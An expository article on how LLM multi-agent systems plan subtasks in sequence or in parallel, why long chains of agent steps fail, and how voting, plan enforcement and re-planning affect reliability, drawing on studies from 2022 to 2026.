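# Sequential and parallel planning in LLM multi-agent workflows, and re-planning after failure

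## Background on plans, agents and dependencies

An LLM multi-agent workflow is a computer system in which several AI agents share the work of a single task. "LLM" stands for large language model, a program that reads text and writes what should come next. The system usually follows a plan, often written by a model, that lists the subtasks and shows which ones depend on others. The agents may do the subtasks in sequence or in parallel. Because tools fail and searches return the wrong documents, many systems also re-plan, which means changing the plan while the work is under way. Re-planning ranges from fixing the affected part of the plan to writing a new plan for all the remaining work.

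The basic design comes from ReAct (Yao et al., 2022), a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planning ahead and splitting work among several agents came soon after. By late 2026, ordinary products such as the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, let one agent hand parts of a job to others that run in parallel (Zhang, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026).

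### The agent loop and the context window

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The program around the model first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request, such as one to search the web for a company's price list. The program, not the model, runs the search, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

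Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same loop into symbols. If $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, the model picks an action $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the next history is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

where $\oplus$ means "append" and $h_0$ contains only the task. Each choice is therefore a function of everything that has happened so far, relevant or not.

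The model's context window limits how long the history can grow. The window is the largest number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a long job may fill the window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues against relying on this because cutting or summarising permanently loses information, which could include a constraint from twenty steps earlier.

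A model recalls the contents of its context window less accurately as the number of tokens rises, well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot". The decline is gradual, and Anthropic finds it in all models, though it is steeper in some. Plans are especially vulnerable to this. *HyMem* (2026) divides an agent's history into information that matters for planning and raw traces of execution. The traces typically grow faster, so the plan becomes a shrinking share of what the model reads.

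### Orchestrators and workers

A workflow can avoid crowding one context window by spreading the work over several. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A worker, or subagent, is an agent that carries out one part and reports back. Each worker has its own context window, tools and instructions, as Anthropic explains in *Building agents* (2026).

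Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context window so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates the window beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on the task. The workers search independently and return their findings, which the lead agent combines before deciding whether it needs more. The instructions matter because a worker has little other information. When early versions of the lead agent gave vague instructions about the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

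According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This saves space in the orchestrator's context window, but the orchestrator doesn't receive the rest of the worker's context.

Kim and colleagues call the layout with an orchestrator and workers "centralized" and describe three others. In the "independent" layout, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them against each other. In the "decentralized" layout, every agent exchanges messages with every other. The "hybrid" layout keeps the orchestrator and adds a few messages between workers. The orchestrator can also be ordinary code instead of a model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own course. Many real systems mix the two,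 with an ordinary program handing out subtasks that a model has just generated.

Delegation is optional and is not the default. In October 2026 Anthropic advised companies to merge many of their routers, planners and specialist workers back into one main agent. It recommended keeping separate workers where a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills, where tasks need to run in parallel, or where one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

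### Plans and dependency graphs

Suppose a purchasing manager asks such a system for a report comparing three suppliers, A, B and C. A reasonable plan has eight subtasks, where a subtask is one unit of work that one agent or one tool call does. Each supplier needs one search for its documents, which takes 2 minutes, and one extraction of the figures from those documents, which takes 3 minutes. Another subtask compares the figures in 4 minutes, and the last writes the report in 5.

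A dependency holds between two subtasks when one needs something that the other produces or decides. Each extraction needs the search for its own supplier, the comparison needs all three extractions, and the report needs the comparison. If we draw every subtask as a box and every dependency as an arrow, we get a dependency graph. This graph has three separate lanes, one for each supplier, running from search to extraction. The lanes meet at the comparison, and an arrow leads from there to the report. No arrow runs from one lane to another, because supplier B's figures don't depend on what the search for supplier A finds.

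Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph because the arrows point one way and following them never leads back to the starting point. A loop would leave a subtask waiting for its own result. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), in which a model writes plans of this kind, defines a plan as a pair $P = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of subtasks and $E$ is the set of arrows. An arrow $(j, k)$ means that subtask $k$ must use the result of subtask $j$. To rule out loops, the model has to give each subtask a higher number than any subtask it depends on. For the supplier report, we could number the searches 1 to 3, the extractions 4 to 6, the comparison 7 and the report 8. A subtask is ready once everything it depends on has finished, so only the searches are ready at the start. The system sends all the ready subtasks to workers together, feeds the results back to the model and repeats until no subtasks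 remain.

In a sequential plan, agents carry out subtasks one at a time in a fixed order. In a parallel plan, they carry out independent subtasks at the same time. The shape of the dependency graph determines how much time this can save. If every subtask depends on the one before it, the graph is a chain and no subtasks can run in parallel.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GraSP, whose dependency graph has more than one type of arrow. Data dependencies (a subtask needs another's output) and state dependencies (it needs the world to be in a condition that another brings about) constrain execution, while a looser type of arrow can express a preference about order. The paper also distinguishes graphs that only describe a plan from graphs used to execute it. With Plan Like a Graph, a model represents the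 ordering constraints and works out the shortest completion time, but the experiments don't carry out any of the work. LLMCompiler does execute its plan, filling in the arguments of each tool call from the results of finished calls and starting each call as soon as it is ready.

### Ways to organise the work

The simplest method is to act without a plan. The agent looks at the history, takes one step and looks again, as in ReAct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this step-wise planning in *Beyond Entangled Planning*. The agent can respond immediately to surprises, but they argue that this method is short-sighted on long tasks.

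The opposite policy is to follow a fixed plan, where the model writes out all the steps at the start and then executes them. Sometimes a developer writes the steps in advance. In what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, for example, each model call works on the output of the previous one, possibly with a programmed check in between. A fixed plan covers the whole job, but without such checks, later steps use bad results from earlier ones. If the search for supplier B returns a brochure with no prices, the extraction step still runs on the brochure.

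An agent can also keep a plan and revise it after each step. Codex gives its model a tool named update_plan, which takes a plan and an explanation as arguments. Each change of plan is therefore a tool call and goes into the same history as the model's other tool calls.

Li and colleagues tested agents of all three types on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need facts from several documents. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent without a plan answered 72% correctly, the one with a fixed plan 55%, and Plan-and-Act, which revises its plan on feedback, 57%. Counting only the questions each agent finished, the figures were 73%, 75% and 85%. The planning agents finished fewer questions but were right more often on those they finished, which may have been the easier ones. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

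Delegating to workers can be combined with any of these three methods. An orchestrator might assign workers according to a fixed plan or revise the plan after each worker reports, and a worker may well proceed step by step within its own subtask.

### Running order and dependency order

An agent working alone on the supplier report will probably search for A, then B, then C, though the task doesn't require that order. A person or program chooses the running order, and a scheduler may change it as long as it respects the dependency order, which is determined by the work itself.

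The agent loop tends to hide this difference. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a position paper without experiments, describes the loop as a scheduler that has at most one unit of work active at a time. Of the 70 open-source agent projects Wei surveyed, 42 use it. When such an agent has to edit code and then run the tests, the dependency is recorded only as text in the context window, and no mechanism stops the model from running the tests first.

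Running searches in sequence can also create dependence where the task has none. In the equations from Kim and colleagues, each action is a function of the whole history. When the agent searches for supplier C, that history contains its findings on A and B, so a different result for A could change how it searches for C, even though the graph has no arrow between them. Sometimes this helps, for instance if the agent reuses a search phrase that worked, but it can also do harm, for instance if the agent mixes up two suppliers' figures.

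*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some evidence of the harm. Coleman and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an early open model, short stories with questions about them. When each story had its own context, the model answered every question correctly. When they added stories to a single context, accuracy fell, reaching around 75% at eight stories. Summarising the older stories did not prevent the decline, but keeping only a fixed number of the most recent stories stabilised accuracy. Vicuna is far weaker than current models, so I would not apply the 75% figure to them.

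The problem persists with much more recent models. In Zhang's extended coding runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress in every comparison than one that resumed its old conversation. This result does not separate the effect of conversation length from that of interference between unrelated parts of the work.

Subtasks can run in sequence without the side effect. Task-Decoupled Planning, proposed by Li and colleagues, builds a dependency graph and works through the ready subtasks one at a time. The prompt for each subtask contains only its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and the steps taken so far within it. The search for supplier C would still run third, but its prompt would contain nothing about A or B. The method cut token use by up to 82% compared with earlier planning methods. Quality improved less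 consistently. On ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for science tasks, the method scored lower than the step-by-step agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 (56 against 58) and higher with GPT-4o (53 against 51).

A developer can also look for dependencies in the record of a completed run. The software in *ContextRender* (2026) tracks which later steps and tool calls reuse values that an earlier tool result introduced. This would catch a price copied from a document into a table, but it would probably miss an early result that changed a later decision without passing on any value.

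### What "parallel planning" can mean

People use the phrase for different things. Most often they mean one plan with parallel branches, all of which the task needs, like the three supplier lanes. Wei calls this constructive parallelism and Anthropic calls it sectioning. The term "parallel plan" also refers to this kind of plan.

Other writers use "parallel" to mean several rival plans or attempts that run at once. An orchestrator might draft one plan that goes supplier by supplier and another that goes topic by topic (prices, then delivery times, then quality), run both and keep the better report. Wei calls this competitive parallelism and gives the example of an agent that tries two fixes for a bug and stops when one succeeds. Anthropic describes a similar approach, voting, in which the system runs the same task several times and uses the outputs together, for example by having several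 prompts review a piece of code for security flaws. Rival attempts improve the odds that something works, but the system throws some of the work away. Parallel branches avoid this waste, but if the branch for supplier B fails, the report will lack that supplier's information.

Finally, an orchestrator can continue planning while earlier steps are still running. A system can run branches in parallel without doing this. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system started its workers in parallel and then waited for the whole set to finish, so it could not steer a worker midway, and one slow search could hold up everything. Anthropic expected that letting agents work asynchronously would eventually be worth the added difficulty of coordinating results, keeping the state consistent, and dealing with errors that spread from one worker to another. Planning early also requires guessing at results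 that have not arrived. If the orchestrator has already laid out a three-way comparison when the search for supplier C reveals that the company has closed, it has to change a plan that is partly carried out.

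## How sequential plans break down

In a sequential plan, a mistake in one subtask can spoil all the later ones. A common explanation is that each step has a small chance of going wrong, and these chances compound over a long chain. The arithmetic is correct, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 contradict some of its assumptions about how agents fail.

### What goes wrong along the chain

Later steps in a sequential plan can treat a wrong early result as fact. Suppose the extraction for supplier A reads the price of a box of twelve as the price of one unit. The number is in the right format and no tool reports an error, so the comparison ranks A as far too expensive and the report repeats the ranking. This is a silent failure, in which a subtask returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes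 a real case in which agents working as a pipeline had to estimate a probability. The later stages committed to a confident figure without checking that the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without any hard error signal.

An agent may also plan before it has the facts it needs. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, but it didn't know where the tomato was. It wrote two candidate plans, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and found the tomato there. An agent that had only the fridge plan and followed it exactly would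 have failed at the third step and every later step, although the plan was a sensible guess when the model wrote it.

Information also gets lost when one agent hands work to another. In a case from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a "Phone Agent" knew the required username format but did not pass it on to its supervisor, which needed it for the next step. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the study of such failures to agents that keep their working state private. Some of the failures it lists are sharper versions of known problems, such as a lead agent that does not ask for clarification when it should. Others have no counterpart in the earlier work, such as a capability that no agent on the team discovers.

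Finally, an agent may stop following its own plan, as also happened in the tomato run. After heating the tomato, the agent should have gone to the garbage can, a step that both of its plans contained. Instead it opened, closed and used the microwave, checked its inventory, took the tomato out, heated it again and examined it. The printed trace ends after twenty actions with the tomato still in the agent's hands.

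### The argument that errors multiply

Suppose that each step of a chain succeeds with probability $p$. The argument then adds three premises. Every step is necessary, so one failure ruins the task. Errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Nothing corrects an error once an agent has made it. Under these conditions, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

The supplier report from the previous section has eight subtasks. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole report is correct with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so the workflow fails about one time in three. For the report to be correct 95% of the time, each subtask would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

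Running the three supplier lanes in parallel gets the manager the report sooner, but the report is wrong just as often. The same eight subtasks still have to succeed, and the order in which we multiply their success rates doesn't change the product.

The formula has an optimistic side as well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find the longest chain an agent can complete with a given success rate $s$:

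$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has about an even chance of completing 14 steps in a row. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69. An improvement of four percentage points, which would look modest on a benchmark of short questions, therefore makes the chain five times as long. In a 2023 talk, computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models of this kind are "doomed". The same assumptions also imply that small improvements in per-step reliability allow much longer chains, so we can conclude little from his argument until we know whether they hold.

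### Necessary steps and constant failure rates

Whether every step is necessary depends on what counts as success. If the purchasing manager would accept a report covering two of the three suppliers, each lane succeeds with probability $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$, and at least two of the three succeed with probability 97%. Including the comparison and the final write-up, the whole plan then has an 88% chance of success instead of 66%. In real work, many failed steps make the result worse but still usable. When software has to compile or a payment has to reach the right account, a single failed step is more likely to ruin the result.

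Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for the multiplying pattern in real agents. He used data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success with the time a human needs for the same task. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. For example, an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

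The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the fit tests these premises only in combination, so it cannot show that each one is true.

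People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the sample may mix people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, $k$, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls when $k$ is lower. Every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly near 0.6, while humans had a $k$ of about 0.37. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail at each point as they get further into a task, and the multiplying argument overstates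 the risk of failure on long tasks.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion does not follow from the data, because METR's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half 20%, an agent completes on average 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks. The completion rate falls much more over the first ten steps than over the next ten, so the failure rate seems to decline even though no task has become safer. Most of the hard tasks fail early, so the ones that remain are mostly easy. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

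In the same example, the average chance of success on one step is 89.5%. The usual calculation estimates success over ten steps as $0.895^{10}$, or 33%, but the true figure is 51%. Multiplying the average step accuracy in this way understates success whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

Zhao shows that repeated runs help separate these effects. If tasks vary greatly in difficulty, an agent tends to pass some every time and fail others every time, so the agreement between runs shows how much difficulty varies. Applied to METR's data, this method gave no evidence that failure rates decline within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, it pointed to rising rates. Both findings depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are exactly as hard as they would be as a complete task, so Zhao tested that separately.

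The test used a chain of small calculations, $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$, with the coefficients listed in the prompt. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the entire task and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Repeating the experiment on new chains gave the same result. The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

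The failure rate depends on how much else is in the prompt. Longer lists of coefficients accounted for most of the effect in the small Qwen model and about half in the other model, though they added only 144 tokens on Qwen. When Zhao replaced the chain with expressions that did not depend on one another, the model still lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy in the longer version, so length alone can lower accuracy on steps the model could otherwise do.

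When Zhao gave Qwen the true value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate fell back to the level of the first 24 steps. A workflow can do the same by splitting a long chain into shorter ones with fresh contexts, but this only helps if something has verified the value passed to each new chain.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The independence premise matters less than people tend to think. By the rules of probability,

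$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, i-1 \text{ correct}),$$

and this is true whether or not errors influence one another. For an error-free run, all that counts is how well the agent performs when everything so far has gone right. What happens after a first mistake matters only for tasks that can survive one.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy both on a single step and over many steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and in each turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The prompts supplied the plan and the numbers, so the models didn't have to plan or recall anything from training. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, made an error within 15 turns more than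 half the time. A constant accuracy of 95% per step would produce the same result, although the model could do a single step correctly nearly every time.

They then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after reading its own. Larger models handled long histories better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still deteriorated when it contained errors.

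In a long agent run, later steps therefore use the first wrong result, as the comparison uses the misread price, and the model also becomes less accurate on unrelated steps. In the experiment, Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not self-condition, even when every answer in their history was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect in models without such reasoning. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

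Since most agents now use reasoning models, self-conditioning may be less of a concern than it was in 2025. Models can also handle longer chains than before. In a version of the task that required adding many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps under the product rule. However, the task is artificial, and according to the paper, doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and more than one plan may be correct.

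### Correcting each step

Of the three premises, the easiest to remove by design is that nothing corrects an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) removed it for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting them all right in a single pass is effectively zero.

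Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate agent. The agent sees the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move together with the new position. The system asks several agents for the same move and accepts the first answer that leads every rival by $k$ votes. It also throws away answers that are too long or badly formatted, since the authors had found that both are signs of a confused model. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and only one wrong answer competes with it, the vote picks the right one with probability

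$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For the supplier report, the formula with no vote ($k = 1$) gives the same 95% per subtask and 66% overall as before. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the overall success rate to 98%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Over a million steps at 99.9% each, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises slightly faster than the length of the chain.

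MAKER completed all of the moves without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without written reasoning, and a voting lead of three. Long chains of model calls therefore don't have to fail, but errors have to be corrected at each move. If one agent handles several moves at a time, two agents seldom agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on the answers to their long sums, where each vote covered the entire calculation.

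Few workflows resemble this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and fixed the size of each step in advance, so the agents had no planning to do. The position of the disks gives the next agent everything it needs, whereas a summary of a supplier's contract always leaves something out. Votes are also easy to count in the puzzle because moves either match exactly or differ, while two written comparisons of suppliers may agree in substance but share almost no sentences. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether such answers are equivalent, but they did not test this.

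Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that when a wrong answer is more common, adding voters makes it more likely to win. If the price list prints the box price in large type and the unit price in a footnote, most agents may misread it in the same way, and the vote will confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of such shared errors. When they left suspicious answers in the count, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict. Even in the full run, which discarded such answers, one step took 18 rounds to decide. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory of when checks along a chain keep errors near zero, however long the chain is. It treats MAKER as an example of the right structure, although its theorems cover sound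 checks and not random votes. It also excludes debates between agents, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong.

### What failed runs look like

These experiments isolate one cause at a time, whereas Cemri and colleagues studied records of systems that had failed at ordinary tasks such as writing software. Six expert annotators read traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 failure modes using grounded theory, a social science method of deriving categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. When annotators applied the finished list independently, their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The team then used a language model to label a larger collection, which holds 1,642 traces in the latest version of the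 paper.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
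| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

The study doesn't directly measure how many failures are due to planning, because none of its failure modes is labeled that way. The five system-design modes add up to about 44%, but that isn't the share of bad plans, since the largest of them, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, occur while agents are carrying out a plan. Two other modes, drifting away from the task and acting against one's own reasoning, come closest to an agent abandoning its plan, and together they make up about 21%. The remaining failures can't be divided into planning failures and others without knowing what each plan contained.

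The percentages also depend on the systems studied. An earlier version of the paper put the three categories at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets occur only when agents share one process. A team whose members keep separate contexts would not have these failures, which include the most common one in the table.

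A failure mode that appears in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) therefore compares failed runs with successful ones on newer models. Incorrect checking distinguished the two groups most clearly. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, in 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B, so a faulty check does not always make a run fail. These results fit the view that a silent failure in a chain of steps does the most harm when a later step approves it.

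Poor organisation can cause failures that seem to come from the model. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, and its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and user requests.

### Plans that agents write and then don't follow

Oota and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, asked whether agents carry out the plans they announce. They distinguish four planning modes:

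- A *predefined* plan is a complete list of steps that the agent follows without changes.
- A *sequential* plan, in their narrower use of the word, lets the agent carry out one step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps.
- A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, which an orchestrator hands to workers.
- A *search* plan contains several rival plans. The system carries out each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run without knowing which ones succeeded.

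The experiment compared three set-ups, using the same model in each. In the first, a plain ReAct agent acted one step at a time with no written plan. In the second, the model chose one of the four modes and wrote a plan, and the same ReAct agent received the plan in its prompt. In the third, a program built for the chosen mode received the plan, and the program rather than the model determined what happened next. The tests covered ALFWorld, two benchmarks of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and each configuration ran with three random seeds.

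A rule-based verifier checked whether the ReAct agent kept to its plan by matching the planned steps to the agent's actions. It allowed extra actions in between but required every step it could match to appear in the right order. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent looked on two countertops before it found the mug, and the verifier still counted the plan as kept.

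By this lenient standard, agents kept their plans in only 22% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, according to the paper's summary, but its detailed results include a figure of 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. The rate on WebArena was higher, at 42% to 68% depending on the model, though the paper's text gives a narrower and higher range. Agents kept longer plans much less often: on ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. They were especially unlikely to keep hierarchical plans, typically doing so in fewer than a quarter of runs on the first three benchmarks.

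A plan that the agent does not follow should bring little benefit, and that is what happened. On ALFWorld, writing a plan raised DeepSeek's success rate from 0.44 to 0.48, and on SWE-bench the rate fell from 0.38 to 0.36. Enforcing a plan's structure had a much larger effect on ALFWorld:

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
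| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Predefined, enforced | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sequential, enforced | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Search, enforced | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The main result is DeepSeek's rise from 0.48 to 0.92. Part of that gain comes from search getting several attempts at each task, a little over three on average in ALFWorld, rather than from following a plan. In a control that ran the plain ReAct agent three times and let the same judge choose, search still came out ahead by 0.12 to 0.38. The hierarchical program reached 0.84 with a single attempt, which is perhaps the fairer comparison with 0.48.

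The cleanest test of enforcement is the predefined mode, where the program makes the agent follow a fixed list. In this mode DeepSeek gained 8 percentage points, Qwen gained 1, and Gemma, which had performed very poorly on its own, gained 36. The other programs also revise the plan after each step, give each subgoal to a worker, or try several plans, and these additions account for most of the improvement in the two stronger models, DeepSeek and Qwen. The paper's conclusion that execution matters more than the written plan still holds if "execution" includes these additions.

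The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek scored 0.36 with a plan in the prompt and 0.44 with the hierarchical program. On Mind2Web, where all success rates were low, DeepSeek's best program scored 0.057, compared with 0.058 for the plain agent without a plan. In ALFWorld and WebArena, the specialised programs helped most on long tasks, where a plain agent is most likely to lose track of its plan.

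The models also chose modes poorly. When DeepSeek picked a mode for each ALFWorld task itself, it scored 0.72, much less than it would have scored by always using search. Across the benchmarks, the models' choices were no better than picking modes at random in the same overall proportions. Showing a model examples of tasks paired with suitable modes helped in most cases, by up to 0.16.

The study also provides evidence against the premise that every step in a plan is necessary. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans on ALFWorld averaged 13 executable steps. The model finished every step within the action limit in only 37% of tasks, but it succeeded in 84%. Nearly half of the tasks must therefore have succeeded with part of the plan undone. Multiplying the accuracies of 13 steps would have given a far lower predicted success rate.

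### Whether to blame the plan

A run can fail even when its plan is correct, though the plan is an easy target for blame because it is written down and easy to criticise. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models given a correct plan still failed after a few turns. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often blamed poor reasoning or planning for mistakes in carrying out simple steps.

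Oota and colleagues found much the same with plans that models wrote themselves. A language model judge scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. DeepSeek's plans for the generic agent and the sequential program both scored 2.84, but their success rates were 48% and 64%. Its search plans scored only 2.53 but succeeded in 91% of the runs used for this comparison. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan score and success never exceeded 0.18.

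This result does not show that plans don't matter. Most of the scores fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so a strong correlation was unlikely even if plan quality matters. A judge who sees only the plan also cannot know that the tomato is not in the fridge. A plan that sends the agent to the fridge will look fine to that judge, but an agent that follows it will fail. An agent that departs from the faulty plan is doing the right thing, even though the verifier counts the departure against it.

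Even people who read the full record find it hard to say what happened. Two annotators independently judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 ALFWorld runs, and they agreed in 71% of cases (kappa 0.35). The verifier agreed with each of them about as well (kappa 0.31 and 0.34). Language models are no more dependable at judging the cause. In *MAESTRO*, several models given the same final answers and definitions of failure disagreed about what had gone wrong. Any precise figure for the share of failures due to planning is therefore uncertain.

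When an agent fails, rerunning the task gives better evidence of the cause than rereading the log. A developer can run the same plan again with a program that enforces it. If the plan then succeeds several times, it was good enough and the agent had strayed from it. If it fails at the same step each time, the plan is probably wrong, or the step is beyond the model. Without this test, a system may respond to every failure by writing a new plan and giving it to the same agent that abandoned the old one.

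## How a parallel plan is built and how much time it saves

A parallel plan can shorten the wait for a result, but it doesn't make any subtask more likely to succeed. How much time it saves depends on the shape of the dependency graph and on the extra work of splitting a job among agents. Running several rival plans at once can also save time.

### Planning around results that don't exist yet

A model that plans the whole supplier report in advance has to describe the extraction for supplier A before any search has found supplier A's documents. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, solved this with placeholders. A planner model writes a list of steps and gives each one a label, such as #E1, that stands for whatever the step will return. Later steps can then refer to the label. Part of a plan for the supplier report might look like this:

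- #E1: search for supplier A's price list
- #E4: extract the unit price and delivery time from #E1
- #E7: compare the figures in #E4, #E5 and #E6

Workers, which in ReWOO are tools or separate model calls, carry out the steps. The program replaces each label with the real result before passing it on. A solver model then reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer. ReWOO did better when the prompt told the solver to use the results with caution. Xu and colleagues think this is because the solver can partly make up for mistakes by the planner or the workers.

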